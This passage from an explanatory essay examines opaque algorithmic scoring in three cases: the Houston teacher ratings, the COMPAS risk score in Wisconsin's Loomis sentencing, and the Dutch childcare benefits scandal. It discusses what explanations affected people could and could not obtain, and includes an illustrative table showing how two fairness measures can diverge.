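| C | 8 | +1 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 10 | +3 | 10 | +2 |

Correcting teacher A's result raises the average from 7 to 8, so everyone else's score falls by a point. The district did not want to recalculate all its scores whenever one teacher found an error, so it left known errors uncorrected.

In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith ruled that the teachers' claim about unfair procedure could go to trial, but rejected their other constitutional claims, including one that the ratings were irrational. SAS could keep its secrets, but if the secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the district would have to stop using the software for such decisions. Under the European approach, by contrast, a judge examines the secret and decides how much of it to disclose.

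The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on these scores as long as teachers had no way to verify them, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs. The teachers never received an explanation of their scores, and they won because the district couldn't give them one. They could afford to prove this because they had a union. The settlement protected all the district's teachers, but it didn't establish whether any particular teacher had deserved a better rating.

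### Eric Loomis and the risk score

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted the use of a score calculated by a secret method in criminal sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting in 2013. Loomis denied this, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether someone will commit another crime. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

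Loomis could see his scores and the information about him used to produce them, but the company that made COMPAS, then called Northpointe, would not reveal how it weighted that information. He argued that he therefore couldn't check whether the scores were accurate, that the program predicted the behaviour of groups and not his own, and that it was wrong to take his sex into account.

The court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It accepted the program's use of sex as a factor because men and women reoffend at different rates and the program would be less accurate without it.

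The first part of this reasoning confuses errors in the data with errors in how the program weighs the data. Loomis could confirm that the program had his record right, but not that it gave the record sensible weight. He also could not find out how much being a man had raised his score. One of the judges, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote separately that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court declined.

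The court did restrict how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and reports that include it must warn them, for example, that the weights are secret, that nobody had tested the program on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it overestimated the risk posed by minority offenders. These warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but no way to tell which scores are wrong.

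Loomis's sentence stood, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017. He had access to his own data but no explanation of how his risk score was calculated, and he was one person challenging one sentence. Even an explanation might not have changed the result, because the Wisconsin Supreme Court believed the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It had obtained the scores through a public records request and did the analysis without an explanation of any individual score. Among those not charged with a new crime within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because Black and white defendants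 with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates.

Both findings can be true, as an invented example with 100 defendants in each group shows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend (60%) | 30, of whom 18 reoffend (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 40, of whom 12 reoffend (30%) | 70, of whom 21 reoffend (30%) |
| Rated high risk among those who don't reoffend | 24 of 52 (46%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |

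A high score means the same for both groups, but a Black defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question. People could raise it only after comparing thousands of scores with later outcomes, and no single defendant's file contains that data.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays a large part of many parents' childcare costs, usually in advance, and can reclaim the money later. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay far more than was fair. Some lost their homes or jobs.

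Much of the harm came from an all-or-nothing repayment rule that had nothing to do with software. For example, a family's childcare might cost €13,000, of which the state paid €12,000. If the parents could prove payment of only €900 of the remaining €1,000, the tax office would often demand the whole €12,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this rule for years before abandoning it in October 2019.

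From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was Dutch. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials were not told why the model had flagged an application, so they had no explanation to give the applicant.

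When the tax office suspected organised fraud, it also sometimes looked for other applicants of the same nationality. It had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted them, and still held them for about 1.4 million people in 2018. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that these practices were unlawful, and that using nationality in the risk model and in fraud investigations was discriminatory. In 2021, it fined the tax office €2.75 million.

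The tax office gave little explanation to parents who asked what they had done wrong. It told some of them that documents were missing, but not which ones. When parents later requested their files, some received pages of blacked-out text. A simple explanation might have prevented many of these debts, because parents could have submitted the right document if the tax office had named it. That explanation would have had to cover why the tax office was reclaiming the money, since the reasons the model selected a file could not show what was missing.

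If an explanation of the risk score had shown parents that their nationality had raised it, they could have complained of discrimination years earlier. Instead, they could see at most that the tax office had their nationality on file. It took an authority with the power to inspect the system to establish how the office used this information.

Parents obtained a remedy mainly because other people persisted and uncovered documents. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents who had used the same childminding agency, noticed how similarly the tax office had treated them. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 such families. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published internal documents, and two members of parliament kept asking questions. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice",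 and the government resigned a month later.

The state promised every wronged parent at least €30,000, but many with larger losses waited years for a full settlement. González Pérez's clients were easier to help than most because they shared an agency and a lawyer. A parent elsewhere with the same unexplained debt had no such group to compare cases with, and may well have assumed that the tax office was right.
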